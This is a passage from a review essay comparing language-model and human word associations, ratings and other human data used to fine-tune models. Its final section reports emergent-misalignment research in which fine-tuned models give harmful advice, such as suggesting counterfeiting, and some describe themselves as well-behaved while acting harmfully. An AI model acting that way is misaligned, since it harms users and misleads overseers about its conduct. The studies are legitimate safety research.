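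Abramski and colleagues gave the English SWOW cues to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the first three words associated with each cue, with *water*, *beach* and *sun* as an example for *sea*. They ran the prompt 100 times per cue to match the 100 participants who responded to each cue in SWOW. Merging spelling variants and plurals left 11,545 cues.

The table compares the results with the human data. A link connects a cue to a response, however often the pair occurs. The last two columns leave out links that occurred only once and words that appear in only one of the two networks.

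| Source | Distinct responses | Links per cue | Human links missing from the model | Model links missing from the human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 116,640 | 101 | | |
| Mistral 7B | 41,369 | 36 | 69% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 105,367 | 67 | 70% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15,275 | 7 | 84% | 24% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave nearly the same three words each time it was given the same cue. Its 300 answers to a cue contained about seven different words, compared with about 100 from people. Most of its associations also occur in the human data, but it misses the great majority of human associations.

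Llama produced almost as many distinct responses as people did, but four fifths of its links between cues and responses don't occur in the human data, so variety alone doesn't make associations human-like. Some of the variety is error. For example, Mistral answered ordinary cues with *input*, *output* or *association*, words that probably came from the prompt. Human data also contain errors, such as one participant's response saying that they had accidentally pressed enter.

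A hundred runs of one model are also not equivalent to a hundred people. Participants differ in age, upbringing and experience, and many of their less common answers come from those differences. The runs differ only because the program picks words at random according to their probabilities.

Abramski and colleagues validated the data using priming, the finding that people recognise a word like *nurse* faster after a related word like *doctor* than after an unrelated one like *doctrine*. They let activation spread through each network from the first word and measured how much reached the second. Related words passed on more activation than unrelated ones in all four networks, by about the same margin. The correlation between activation and people's recognition times was −.63 for the human network and between −.61 and −.66 for the models. But related and unrelated words like these are easy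 to tell apart, and the test had only 50 target words, so it couldn't reveal subtle differences between the networks.

### What temperature changes

How varied a model's answers are depends partly on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each word with the probability that the model assigns to it. At a temperature T, it raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

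new p = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

Suppose three answers have probabilities of .80, .15 and .05. At a temperature of 2, these become .59, .26 and .15, so the less likely answers appear more often. At 0.3, the first answer has a probability of more than .99.

Abramski and colleagues didn't report their temperature setting, so it's unclear how much of the difference between their models comes from it. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* varies the setting, running Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen2.5 32B 100 times on each of 490 SWOW cues at each of four temperatures and analysing only the first response.

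They also measured how typical each response is of people:

typicality = (share of people who gave it − average share for that cue) / standard deviation of the shares

For *beach*, people gave 30 different responses, so the average share is 3.3%. *Sand* accounted for 47%. If the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, *sand* gets a score of about 5.5, and a word that nobody gave gets −0.4. The researchers averaged the scores of all 100 answers to each cue, then averaged across cues.

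| Source | Temperature | Different first responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

A model can score above the human typicality of 1.67 by varying its answers less than people do, so a higher score isn't a sign of success. At a temperature of 1, Qwen answered *beach* with *sand* all 100 times. *Sand* is the most typical answer, but 100 people would not all give it. The researchers compare Qwen to a single prototypical person. Mistral answered *sand* 49% of the time, very close to the human share.

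Raising the temperature makes Mistral's and Llama's answers more varied but less typical, and none of the settings matched people on both measures. This is partly because a higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal without changing their order, so it boosts unlikely words whether or not people would ever say them. If the model ranks a rare human answer below hundreds of words that nobody gives, no temperature can correct the ranking.

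Even Qwen's typical answers don't match people's on every cue. Each of the three models had an average typicality below zero on some cues, meaning its answers were less common among people than the average human response. The researchers suspect that Qwen's size makes it more uniform. That's plausible, but the study included only one large model, so a difference in training could explain it equally well.

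In other respects the models' associations resembled people's. Responses tended to be about as concrete as their cues, though abstract cues usually elicited something more concrete. Rare cues elicited more common words. People agree more on their answers to concrete cues than to abstract ones, but the paper cites an earlier study that didn't find this pattern in model responses.

It also summarises work by Bei Xiao and colleagues with two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models' associations were less varied than people's and less closely related to how fast people recognise words, but they predicted relatedness nearly as well as people's did. Evidently, a model can predict average judgments well even when its responses vary much less than people's.

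### Emotional associations

Narrow responses may also make a model's associations seem more emotional. In *The truth is no diaper*, Vintar and Javoršek (2025) took the 20 most pleasant and 20 most unpleasant Slovene words that had human association data. They asked three models what each word reminded them of and looked up the valence of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source | Pleasant cues | Unpleasant cues |
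|---|---|---|
| People | .73 | .37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .78 | .29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .78 | .29 |
| GaMS-9B, a model adapted to Slovene | .71 | .25 |

All three models gave more negative answers than people did to the unpleasant words, but only Llama and Claude gave more positive answers to the pleasant words. The researchers suggest that opposites may explain the difference between models and people. Unlike the models, which almost never did so, people often answer a word with its opposite, such as *death* with *life*, and this pulls the human average towards the middle.

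Human answers were also less closely related to the cue than the models' answers. One person answered *mom* with a granny baking strudel, and another answered *shot* with *Sarajevo*, probably thinking of the siege. The paper's title comes from someone who answered *truth* with *diaper*, because the two words rhyme in Slovene. For *dangerous*, people gave *man* and *dog*, while the models tended to give near-synonyms such as *risky*.

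Each model gave only three answers per cue, whereas the human data contain about 60. The study therefore compares a model's most likely answers with everything people said, including rhymes and private memories. The three most common human answers might have been as emotional as the models'. Vintar and Javoršek consider 40 cues too few for general conclusions.

### Predicting ratings from model associations

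Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether the differences between human and model associations affect how well they predict people's judgments. They used the neighbour method that Vankrunkelsven and colleagues had applied to human associations. They built four sets of vectors with PPMI, one from the SWOW responses and one from each model in the LLM World of Words. They then used each set to predict judgments of the same words, with the number of neighbours that worked best for that set.

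The table shows the correlations between estimated and actual human ratings.

| Rating | Words | People's associations | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 8,725 | .86 | .81 | .77 | .80 |
| Arousal | 8,725 | .69 | .64 | .60 | .62 |
| Dominance | 8,725 | .75 | .70 | .66 | .69 |
| Concreteness | 10,662 | .86 | .82 | .78 | .83 |

Human associations did best on every rating, by .03 to .09. With so many words, chance can't explain these differences. The amount of data can't explain them either, since the models supplied slightly more responses than people did.

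Lack of variety alone doesn't explain them either, because Llama had nearly ten times as many links per cue as Claude 3.5 Haiku but did worse on all four ratings. Its extra links were probably too unlike human ones to help. Haiku's roughly seven different answers per cue were enough to predict concreteness almost as well as 100 human ones. The most typical responses seem to contain most of what the neighbour method needs.

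The rest of the human responses may still add information. Human associations predicted valence best with 90 neighbours, while Haiku's did so with 11. Haiku's data has so few links that most pairs of cues probably share no response, so the method soon runs out of meaningful neighbours. In the human data, less common responses connect many more words.

The models' shortfall is smaller than that of older text-based vectors. The PPMI vectors that Vankrunkelsven and colleagues cited, built from 1.6 billion words, were roughly .2 behind human associations on valence and dominance, while Mistral's associations were about .05 behind. The two comparisons use different words, so the figures are only a rough guide, but the difference is large.

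Zhang and Ma's results weaken, but don't rule out, the circularity objection that associations predict ratings mainly because similar people performed both tasks. The models' responses predicted valence at .77 to .81 even though no participant typed them. However, the models learned from text that people wrote, possibly including the SWOW data. The remaining advantage of human associations could also come from a process people use both to associate and to rate.

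### Does text lack the information?

It is now hard to argue that text lacks the information needed to predict people's average judgments of emotion. GPT-4o rates valence much as people do, and even models with seven or eight billion parameters produce associations that predict valence well. Word2vec and similar models probably missed a good deal of information that was rare in their training text or that their method couldn't extract.

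It is less clear how well models recover dominance and sensory information from text. Models agree with people less on these ratings, perhaps because writers seldom describe how things feel in the hand or how they move. But a low score from one method of questioning is weak evidence that a model lacks the information, as the *lemon* example shows. The models in these studies are also smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, which may well recover more.

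No model in these studies reproduced the spread of human associations, but text may still contain it. Millions of people with different lives wrote the text, so it should contain many of their unusual connections. The training that turns a language model into a chat assistant may remove some of this variety by rewarding one good answer over many possible ones. Zhang and Ma offer a similar explanation for why models give more rational answers than people in decision experiments. In other parts of their study, newer models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B, answered questionnaires as particular people, using detailed information about each one. The models' answers still varied less than the people's own answers.

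Because of the same training, the models' successful ratings can't show what a model could learn from text alone. Developers adjust chat models using example answers that people have written and people's judgments of which answers are better. When people rate a sympathetic reply to news of a death above a cold one, they teach the model something about how people feel about death. All ten models in Kriegmair and Wulff's study had been trained to follow instructions, and GPT-4o also learned from images. Another of the ten, Microsoft's phi-4, learned partly from text that other models, not people, had written.

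A fairer test would use a fully open model such as OLMo and question it before and after its chat training. The earlier version doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to infer its ratings from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. If those ratings already matched people's ratings of valence, and the training text contained no rating tables, the information must have come from ordinary text. If the earlier version also gave more varied associations, chat training, not the text, would explain much of the lost variety.

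## Training models on word associations and other human data

Developers can fine-tune a trained language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For each example, they adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to make the answer a person gave more probable. Chat models are trained partly this way, and researchers have also fine-tuned models on word associations, word ratings, choices between pictures and decisions in psychology experiments.

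The amount of information in one person's answer varies widely across these tasks. A choice among n equally likely answers contains log₂ n bits. Saying which of two chatbot answers is better therefore gives at most 1 bit, picking the odd one out of three pictures 1.6 bits, and rating a word from 0 to 5 in whole numbers 2.6 bits. In the SWOW data, 100 people give about 38 different first responses to a cue, which would amount to 5.2 bits per response if all 38 were equally common. The real figures are lower because some answers are much more common than others, and part of the remaining information is noise. Bits also don't measure whether the information relates to meaning.

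To find out whether a model has learned anything general, researchers leave some words out of the fine-tuning examples and test it on those. A good result is also evidence about what text contains. The examples didn't include people's responses to these words, so the model must be relying largely on what it had already learned about them from text, and fine-tuning must have taught it how to use that knowledge.

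### Learning to associate

To turn an association into a training signal, a researcher gives the model the cue and computes a penalty, or loss, from the probability it assigns to a participant's response:

loss = −log p(response | cue)

If a share s of people give one particular answer and the model gives it a probability of p, the average loss, with all other answers lumped together, is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

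The average loss is lowest when p, the model's probability for an answer, equals s, the share of people who give it. In SWOW, 47% of people answer *beach* with *sand*. With natural logarithms, a model that gives *sand* a probability of .47 has an average loss of .69, while one that gives it .99 has a loss of 2.45. Training on individual people's answers therefore pushes a model towards the spread of human answers. Training it only on the most common answer would push it towards producing *sand* every time, as Qwen2.5 did.

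De Deyne, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning large language models with human word associations for single-word semantic representation*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the responses of individual SWOW participants. They used the original task instructions and set the temperature so the model's answers were as varied as people's. They tested it on cues they had left out of the fine-tuning and on new, unpublished responses, which the model can't have read during its original training.

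The most common human response typically ranked first among the fine-tuned model's answers and third among the original model's. The spread of the fine-tuned model's answers to each cue was close to what a second group of people would have given. Fine-tuning can achieve this because it can move a word up the model's ranking, which changing the temperature can't do. It also made the model favor short, common and concrete responses, and the model's answers converged on the same well-connected words as people's do.

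To see whether the training helped with anything besides association, De Deyne and colleagues built networks from the trained model's responses, as they had done with human responses in 2019. They used a word's position in the network to predict how fast people recognise it or read it aloud. The predictions were nearly as good as those based on human associations and much better than those based on the original model's responses. Similarities computed from the network were also among the best predictors of people's similarity and relatedness judgments, and often the best.

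Training on associations beat a model built for a wide range of language tasks. This surprised the researchers, but the way they made the predictions makes it less surprising. A model that closely imitates SWOW participants will produce a network like theirs, and that network will predict whatever theirs predicts. The result shows that generated associations can stand in for human ones, but not that the fine-tuned model would give more human-like answers if asked directly how related two words are or how pleasant a word is.

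Even so, generated associations could make it easier to cover new words. Adding a word to SWOW requires responses from 100 more people, while a fine-tuned model can respond to a new cue immediately. De Deyne and colleagues also hope to generate associations for particular groups of people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* mentions an earlier project in which Vintar and colleagues fine-tuned models to produce associations in Slovene and English.

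Word associations vary between cultures, even within one language, so it matters which group supplies the responses. British people may answer *red* with *anger* because they speak of seeing red, while Australians are more likely to think of red tape and answer *bureaucracy*. In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues adapted the word association test to measure this kind of cultural bias in language models and developed a method for reducing it, called CultureSteer. It builds a culture's typical associations into the vectors that the model computes internally. The researchers regard the more obvious approach, telling the model in the prompt to answer like an Australian, as superficial.

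### Learning to rate words

A rating gives one property of one word, so it is easier to interpret than an association but also narrower. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) used ratings to train GPT-4o mini on the properties that language models handle worst. The English ratings cover six kinds of sensation and five parts of the body that people act with. In each training example, the model had to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience a concept in one of these ways, such as by seeing. There were 25,938 examples, one for each of 2,358 words on each of 11 scales.

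They trained another copy of the model on Dutch ratings of the same concepts, though these ratings cover only the six kinds of sensation. They tested the copies on 1,572 words that had not appeared in the training in either language. For each pair of words, they calculated one similarity from the model's ratings and one from people's, then correlated the two sets of similarities, as Hussain and colleagues had done with sets of vectors.

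| Training | Match with people, English words | Match with people, Dutch words (sensation only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | .19 | .13 |
| English ratings | .72 | .64 |
| Dutch ratings | .58 | .72 |

The model trained on Dutch also did much better on English words, although training in the language of the test worked best. It improved from .11 to .35 on ratings of movement, which were not in its training data. This may be because the two kinds of property are correlated, since people use their hands on many of the things they know by touch.

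Wu and colleagues say fine-tuning narrowed an "embodiment gap" caused by a lack of physical experience. But a rating of *apple* contains no information about *hammer*, so the training can't have supplied the missing experience of what the test words name. GPT-4o mini must already have learned much of what it needed from text and images. Before fine-tuning, its ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight had a correlation of −.08 with people's ratings. Yet a model that can describe pictures has very likely learned something about which things are visible. The low correlation more probably came from a wrong interpretation of what the scale measures or how people use it, which the examples corrected.

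The researchers also measured how far the model's 11 ratings of each word were from people's. They converted the distance d into a similarity of 1/(1 + d), which rose from .16 to .41 on average after training on English ratings. This means the error fell very roughly from 1.6 to 0.4 points per scale. The words the original model rated most accurately were not the ones the fine-tuned model rated most accurately. Wu and colleagues conclude that training corrected the worst errors most and reorganised the model's knowledge. A simpler explanation is that training removed most of the systematic errors, and the remaining errors are largely noise in the human ratings, which would have no reason to be related to the earlier errors.

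Training improved taste ratings the least, raising the correlation from .36 to .56. Most words have taste ratings below 1, so the examples contain little variation to learn from. Adding more food words would probably help more than adding words at random.

Another copy of GPT-4o mini was trained instead on 800 multiple-choice questions about what things look, sound, feel, taste and smell like. It did no better than the original at rating words for hearing, smell, sensations inside the body, and actions with the feet or mouth. On touch it improved from .32 to .53, compared with .83 after training on English ratings. The researchers attribute this to the form of the task, and conclude that exposure to human judgments isn't enough if the model learns to use them for a different task. They may be right, but there were 32 times as many English rating examples as questions, so the amount of training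 could also explain the difference.

If training on one task helps so little with another, a model that has learned to rate *lemon* correctly for taste may not describe lemons any better in conversation. This limit doesn't matter to someone who only wants estimated ratings for more words. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which training on 2,000 human ratings greatly improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn words.

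### Picking the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, people see three things and choose the one that is least like the others. This is the same as choosing the most similar pair, as in the triads of words. The largest collection of these choices uses photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) includes 4.70 million choices, gathered online from 12,340 people and covering 1,854 kinds of object. The third object determines which similarities matter. A dog and a cat look alike next to a lorry, but if the third object is a lion, the cat may have more in common with the lion than with the dog.

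There are 1.06 billion ways to choose three of the 1,854 objects, so most combinations remain untested. A sample can still be enough to predict most choices, because a few dozen properties explain most of them. A model fitted to the first 1.46 million choices predicted new ones about as well as a model fitted to the whole collection. The extra data did reveal finer distinctions. The number of properties rose from 49 to 66, and some became more specific. For example, *dessert* replaced a broader property for food. The model also got better at predicting similarity within categories.

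Individuals differ considerably in this task. Other people's choices for the same three objects predict a person's choice about 68% of the time at best, whereas a person who sees the same three objects twice makes the same choice 86% of the time. Some participants may have remembered their answers, since the repeats came only 16 to 20 trials later, but the difference suggests that a good part of the disagreement between people is not just noise.

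Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used these choices to change how vision models represent pictures. Such a model turns each picture into a vector x. The researchers began with one large model and left its vectors as they were, but learned a transformation of them,

x′ = Wx + b

where the table of weights W and the vector b are the same for every picture. The similarity S of two pictures is the sum of products of their new vectors. For three pictures i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the most similar pair is

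p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Suppose the similarity is 2 for a dog and a cat, and 0 for either of them and a lorry. The model predicts that people will pair the dog with the cat 79% of the time. If people do so more often, training adjusts W and b to raise the similarity of the dog and the cat relative to the other two pairs. The researchers used estimates of how people's choices would divide among the three pairs, so the model also learned which choices are difficult. A penalty on W discouraged large changes to which pictures are nearest neighbours.

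This transformation adds very little information about any particular picture. It mainly reweights the existing information, much as a probe can find valence in vectors whose cosines barely reflect it. Psychologists have adjusted text-based vectors similarly by learning a weight for each dimension from people's similarity ratings. The weights also improved predictions for word pairs not in the training data. Researchers could identify the category of a new list using weights learned from lists people produced for 27 categories.

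Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the transformed model as a teacher for other vision models. They used it to sort more than a million photographs into 500 groups, drew 10 million sets of three pictures, two from one group and one from another, and used the teacher to estimate how people would choose. They fine-tuned several other models to reproduce these estimates, then tested them on new human choices collected at three levels of difficulty. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people. Guessing would give 33%.

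| Pictures in each set | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The gains are largest when the models compare broadly different things. Before fine-tuning, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar colour, texture or background, but afterwards it placed them with other animals. On two of the three levels, the models agreed with the majority of people more often than people agreed with one another. This can happen because individuals often depart from the majority, and it doesn't mean the models understand the pictures better than people do.

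Unlike the rating study, this one found gains on quite different tasks. The fine-tuned models' uncertainty about sets of broadly different pictures correlated at about .5 with the time people took to judge them, compared with less than .2 before fine-tuning. The models also became better at classifying pictures from only one labelled example of each class, in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. On a collection of photographs that computers tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had earlier found that a transformation learned from odd-one-out choices also improved predictions for two data sets in which people judged similarity by arranging pictures.

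Training on similarity choices transferred, while training on multiple-choice questions didn't. One possible reason is that the similarity training adjusted the vectors directly, so any task that uses those vectors can benefit. Wu and colleagues trained their model to produce a number or a letter, which it could learn to do without changing its representations much. But the two studies also differ in the amount of data and the kind of model, so this explanation remains a guess.

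These choices reveal little about abstract words such as *freedom* or *paranoia*, because nobody can photograph what they name. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that language models have a similar weakness, because predicting the next word mainly teaches them to distinguish between likely words and teaches them much less about how these relate to unlikely ones. They also warn that copying people more closely isn't always desirable, since human judgments contain mistakes and contradictions and may differ between cultures.

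### Decisions in psychology experiments

Choices in experiments on learning, memory and risk record what people do, which may differ from what they say. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to predict such choices. They trained the resulting model, Centaur, on written transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. A transcript might describe two slot machines, list a participant's earlier choices and winnings, and end with the next choice.

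Centaur predicted the decisions of people whose data was left out of its training better than the original Llama did. In nearly every experiment, it also predicted them better than models that psychologists had designed for the task. It still did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, point out that it can recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas most people manage about seven. A model can therefore predict human choices in the experiments it was trained on and still lack the limits that shape those choices. This is a serious problem if the model is meant as a theory of the mind, but a smaller one if it is only used to predict the results of similar experiments.

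The data are also of limited use for studying word meaning. Choosing the left slot machine, for example, shows something about how a person weighs risks and past winnings, but hardly anything about what *banana* or *grief* means to them.

### Choosing the better answer

Companies collect preference comparisons to make chatbots more useful. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives each answer a score r. It estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

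p(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the estimate is 73%. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

One comparison between two long answers gives at most one bit of information, however many ways the answers differ. Someone might prefer a reply about a death in the family because it is kinder, more accurate or better organised, and the choice doesn't record which. From many comparisons, the reward model can learn what people usually like, including the tone and tact that different subjects call for.

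When a chatbot is trained on people's preferences between answers, its scores depend only on what it writes. If it already avoids unsuitable jokes about funerals, this training doesn't directly change which other things it treats as similar to a funeral. The preferences also contain no information about similarities that never affect which answer people prefer, such as whether *falcon* is closer to *penguin* or to *flamingo*. Changing the chatbot's answers might still reorganise its concepts as a side effect.

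Preference data, like word associations, depend on who provides them. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these data inevitably reflect the cultural backgrounds of the people who make the comparisons.

### Matching brain activity

Unlike all these data, brain recordings don't require people to put anything into words or choose an answer. A single scan measures activity at thousands of points, but much of what it measures is unrelated to the word or picture the person is processing.

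Researchers usually compare a language model with the brain by recording people's brain activity while they listen to a story and giving the model the same text. They then fit a ridge regression, like the probes for word ratings, to predict the activity at each point in the brain from the model's internal vectors. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-out recordings.

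In *Improve Language Model and Brain Alignment via Associative Memory*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether associations would raise this score. People who hear a story about Lucy, a chimpanzee growing up in a psychotherapist's family, may think of how intelligent chimpanzees are, even though the story doesn't mention it. Ten students wrote down what passages in 15 stories brought to mind, and the researchers inserted these associations into the models' input text. Brain scores rose by up to .02 across large areas of the brain. Inserting randomly chosen words didn't raise them, so the content of the additions mattered. Single words and short phrases worked better than full sentences.

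The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023, on 1,000 passages paired with associated words. Its brain scores rose by 2% to 7% in areas involved in associative memory. Even at its best layer, the original model's average score was only about .14, so a 7% gain would be about .01. In one area involved in short-term memory, scores rose by 50% to 60%, but they were low to begin with.

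The brain recordings were used only to fit the regression and test the model, not to train it. GPT-4 wrote the associations in the training examples, and some of the passages came from the stories that people heard in the scanner. Yin and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, and cited an earlier finding that ordinary instruction training doesn't raise brain scores. A fairer comparison would be with a model fine-tuned on the same passages with unrelated words.

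They also mention a 2024 study by Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva, who used brain recordings to fine-tune a speech model to match brain activity more closely. Wu and colleagues hope that such training would overcome the poor transfer between ratings and questions, because brain activity doesn't depend on the format of an answer. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Researchers can show people only a limited number of things in a scanner, which is a practical obstacle to using brain data. For THINGS-data, three people each spent 12 sessions in a scanner looking at pictures of 720 objects, and another four did the same for all 1,854 objects with a device that measures the brain's magnetic fields. The brain-based vectors in psychNorms, which were the worst at predicting word properties, cover between 579 and about 7,500 words, while Hussain and colleagues had association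 data for more than 12,000.

### Comparing the data at equal cost

In the table below, "shown" means that a study measured the point directly, and "suggested" means that it follows from indirect evidence or simple reasoning. "Untested" means that none of the studies described here measured it. The figures in bits are the upper limits given earlier.

| Data | Information per response | Abstract words | Emotional content | Cost | Did the gains carry over? |
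|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word associations | Any word, about 5 bits (suggested) | Covered well (shown) | High, without asking for it (shown) | Low, but 100 people per cue (suggested) | To new cues, and to other judgments through generated associations (shown); to direct questions (untested) |
| Word ratings | One property of one word, 2.6 bits (suggested) | Covered well (shown) | High if the scale asks about feeling (shown) | Low per answer, but each property needs its own scale (suggested) | To new words and another language (shown); to conversation (untested) |
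| Odd-one-out choices | One comparison of three things, 1.6 bits (suggested) | Missing from photographs (shown); large sets of words (untested) | Untested | Low per choice, but over a million choices for 1,854 objects (shown) | To new pictures and other visual tasks (shown); to language models (untested) |
| Decisions in experiments | One decision, 1 bit with two options (suggested) | Untested | Untested | Low if the data already exist (suggested) | To new people and altered tasks (shown); to word meaning (untested) |
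| Preference comparisons | One verdict on two whole answers, 1 bit (suggested) | Whatever users ask about (suggested) | Moderate, through tone and tact (suggested) | Moderate, since people must read both answers (suggested) | To word meaning (untested) |
| Brain recordings | Thousands of noisy measurements (shown) | Present in stories (suggested) | Present in the activity (shown) | High (shown) | To word meaning (untested) |

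For training a language model on what words mean to people, associations offer the best combination of breadth, emotional content and price. Odd-one-out choices have the strongest evidence of transfer, but that evidence is limited to pictures. Because the studies used different models, tests and amounts of data, we can't tell from their gains which kind of response is most useful.

A fair experiment would spend the same amount on each kind of data. Suppose the budget is $10,000 and participants earn $15 an hour, which buys about 667 hours of their time. That is enough for 480,000 associations, ratings or odd-one-out choices at five seconds each, or 40,000 preference comparisons at a minute each. If a brain scanner costs another $500 an hour, the budget covers only 19 hours of recording. These prices and times are invented, but changing them moderately wouldn't affect the comparison much because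 the differences are so large.

The researchers would choose 2,000 words, half of them abstract, with a wide range of valence, and keep 500 of them out of all the training data. The odd-one-out task would use printed words instead of photographs, and the preference comparisons would be between short answers about the same words. The researchers would then train a separate copy of one fully open model, such as OLMo before its chat training, on each kind of data.

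Each copy also needs a control trained on the same responses after the researchers have shuffled them among the words. The control learns the format of the task and which answers are common in general, but nothing about particular words. Any further improvement in the properly trained copy must come from the link between words and responses. To make different tests comparable, the researchers could express this improvement as a share of the room left below the ceiling:

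gain = (score − control's score) / (ceiling − control's score)

If the control scores .60, the trained copy .70 and the ceiling is .90, the gain is one third.

The researchers would test every copy on every task, using the 500 new words. For example, the copy trained on associations would rate words, and the copy trained on ratings would pick the odd one out. A copy's average gain on the tasks it wasn't trained on would measure transfer, while its gain on its own task would matter little. The researchers should also add tasks unlike any of the training, such as predicting how new participants sort the words into piles, or which of two situations they would rather avoid.

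If training on associations teaches a model what people know and feel about words, the gains should extend to ratings, sorting and avoidance. The gains should largely disappear on tasks other than association if the model has only learned to answer as people do in an association task. The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with smaller and larger budgets, because the best choice of data may depend on how much is collected. With the THINGS photographs, tripling the number of human choices hardly improved predictions, so the money might have been better spent on a second kind of data.

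## Whether human-like word meaning brings human-like values

Some researchers hope that giving a model human-like word associations would also make its values more human. Hussain and colleagues suggest that training language models on data such as free associations could align them better with people on some psychological dimensions. Such alignment could mean several things, because a model can describe what people value without acting on those values.

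A model has learned that people find cruelty bad if it can predict how they rate the word *cruelty*. It can do this without sharing their values, as a con artist can understand what victims value. The model also has an evaluative structure if how good or bad things are affects which ones it represents as similar. For example, it might place *torture* closer to *bullying* than to *questioning*, even though torture and questioning often occur together. A model acts on the evaluation if it avoids cruelty, or avoids recommending it, when it could do otherwise.

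A probe can find valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a word's meaning is) in text-based vectors whose cosines barely reflect it, so a model can encode knowledge that does little to structure the similarities between its words. For values, the bigger gap is between either the knowledge or the structure and how the model behaves.

### Knowing better and advising badly

A model could rate every word as people do, with *cruelty* near the bottom and *kindness* near the top, and still tell users to put their savings into a scam. To rate a word, the model only has to predict what people think of it, while its advice depends on what kind of answer its training made probable.

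Researchers don't seem to have tested the word ratings of such a model, but they have built similar models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on bad advice about a single subject such as cars, also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For example, it suggested counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers call this spread from one subject to others emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on good advice didn't cause it.

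In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether such models also describe themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned six copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad advice or code. They then asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer. They also showed each copy descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a harmful one, and asked which it resembled more.

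The copies trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions and nearly always chose the harmful description. The copies trained on insecure code, bad legal advice and bad security advice gave harmful answers to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively, but chose the well-behaved description every time.

These last three copies could apparently still distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. When the copy trained on insecure code had to choose whether it was more likely to write its own answer or an alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful.

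*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a closer match between how models describe themselves and how they behave. Their self-descriptions changed as further training made them harmful and then mostly harmless again. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the three copies that chose the well-behaved description still rated themselves as more harmful (.28 to .41) than the original model did (.04) on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 1. Neither study settles the imagined case, since self-descriptions are not word ratings, but a model can evidently answer questions about harm well and still give users harmful answers.

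### Inferring moral judgments from associations

The argument that associations could give a model human values has four steps: associations contain evaluations, training on them passes those evaluations to the model, human-like concepts then make human values easier to learn from a few examples, and the learned values guide the model's behavior.

The evidence is best for the claim that associations contain evaluations. They predict valence and dominance well, and they also contain some information about morality. Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, measured it by checking the responses to a cue against a list of 1,705 moral words:

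moral relevance = responses on the moral list / all responses

For example, if 24 of 300 responses to *cigarette* were words on the list, such as *bad*, the score would be .08. The method needs no training.

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries about issues such as abortion. Association scores from SWOW data in English, Dutch and Rioplatense Spanish matched the survey answers better than scores from word2vec, BERT and GPT-3.5 did. Only GPT-4's scores matched the answers as closely.

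The score measures how much people moralise something, not whether they approve of it. Ramezani and Xu therefore dropped the sign of the survey answers, so that strong approval and strong condemnation both counted as high moral relevance. If they averaged the answers first, as their description suggests, an issue that divides a country evenly between approval and condemnation would count as having no moral relevance.

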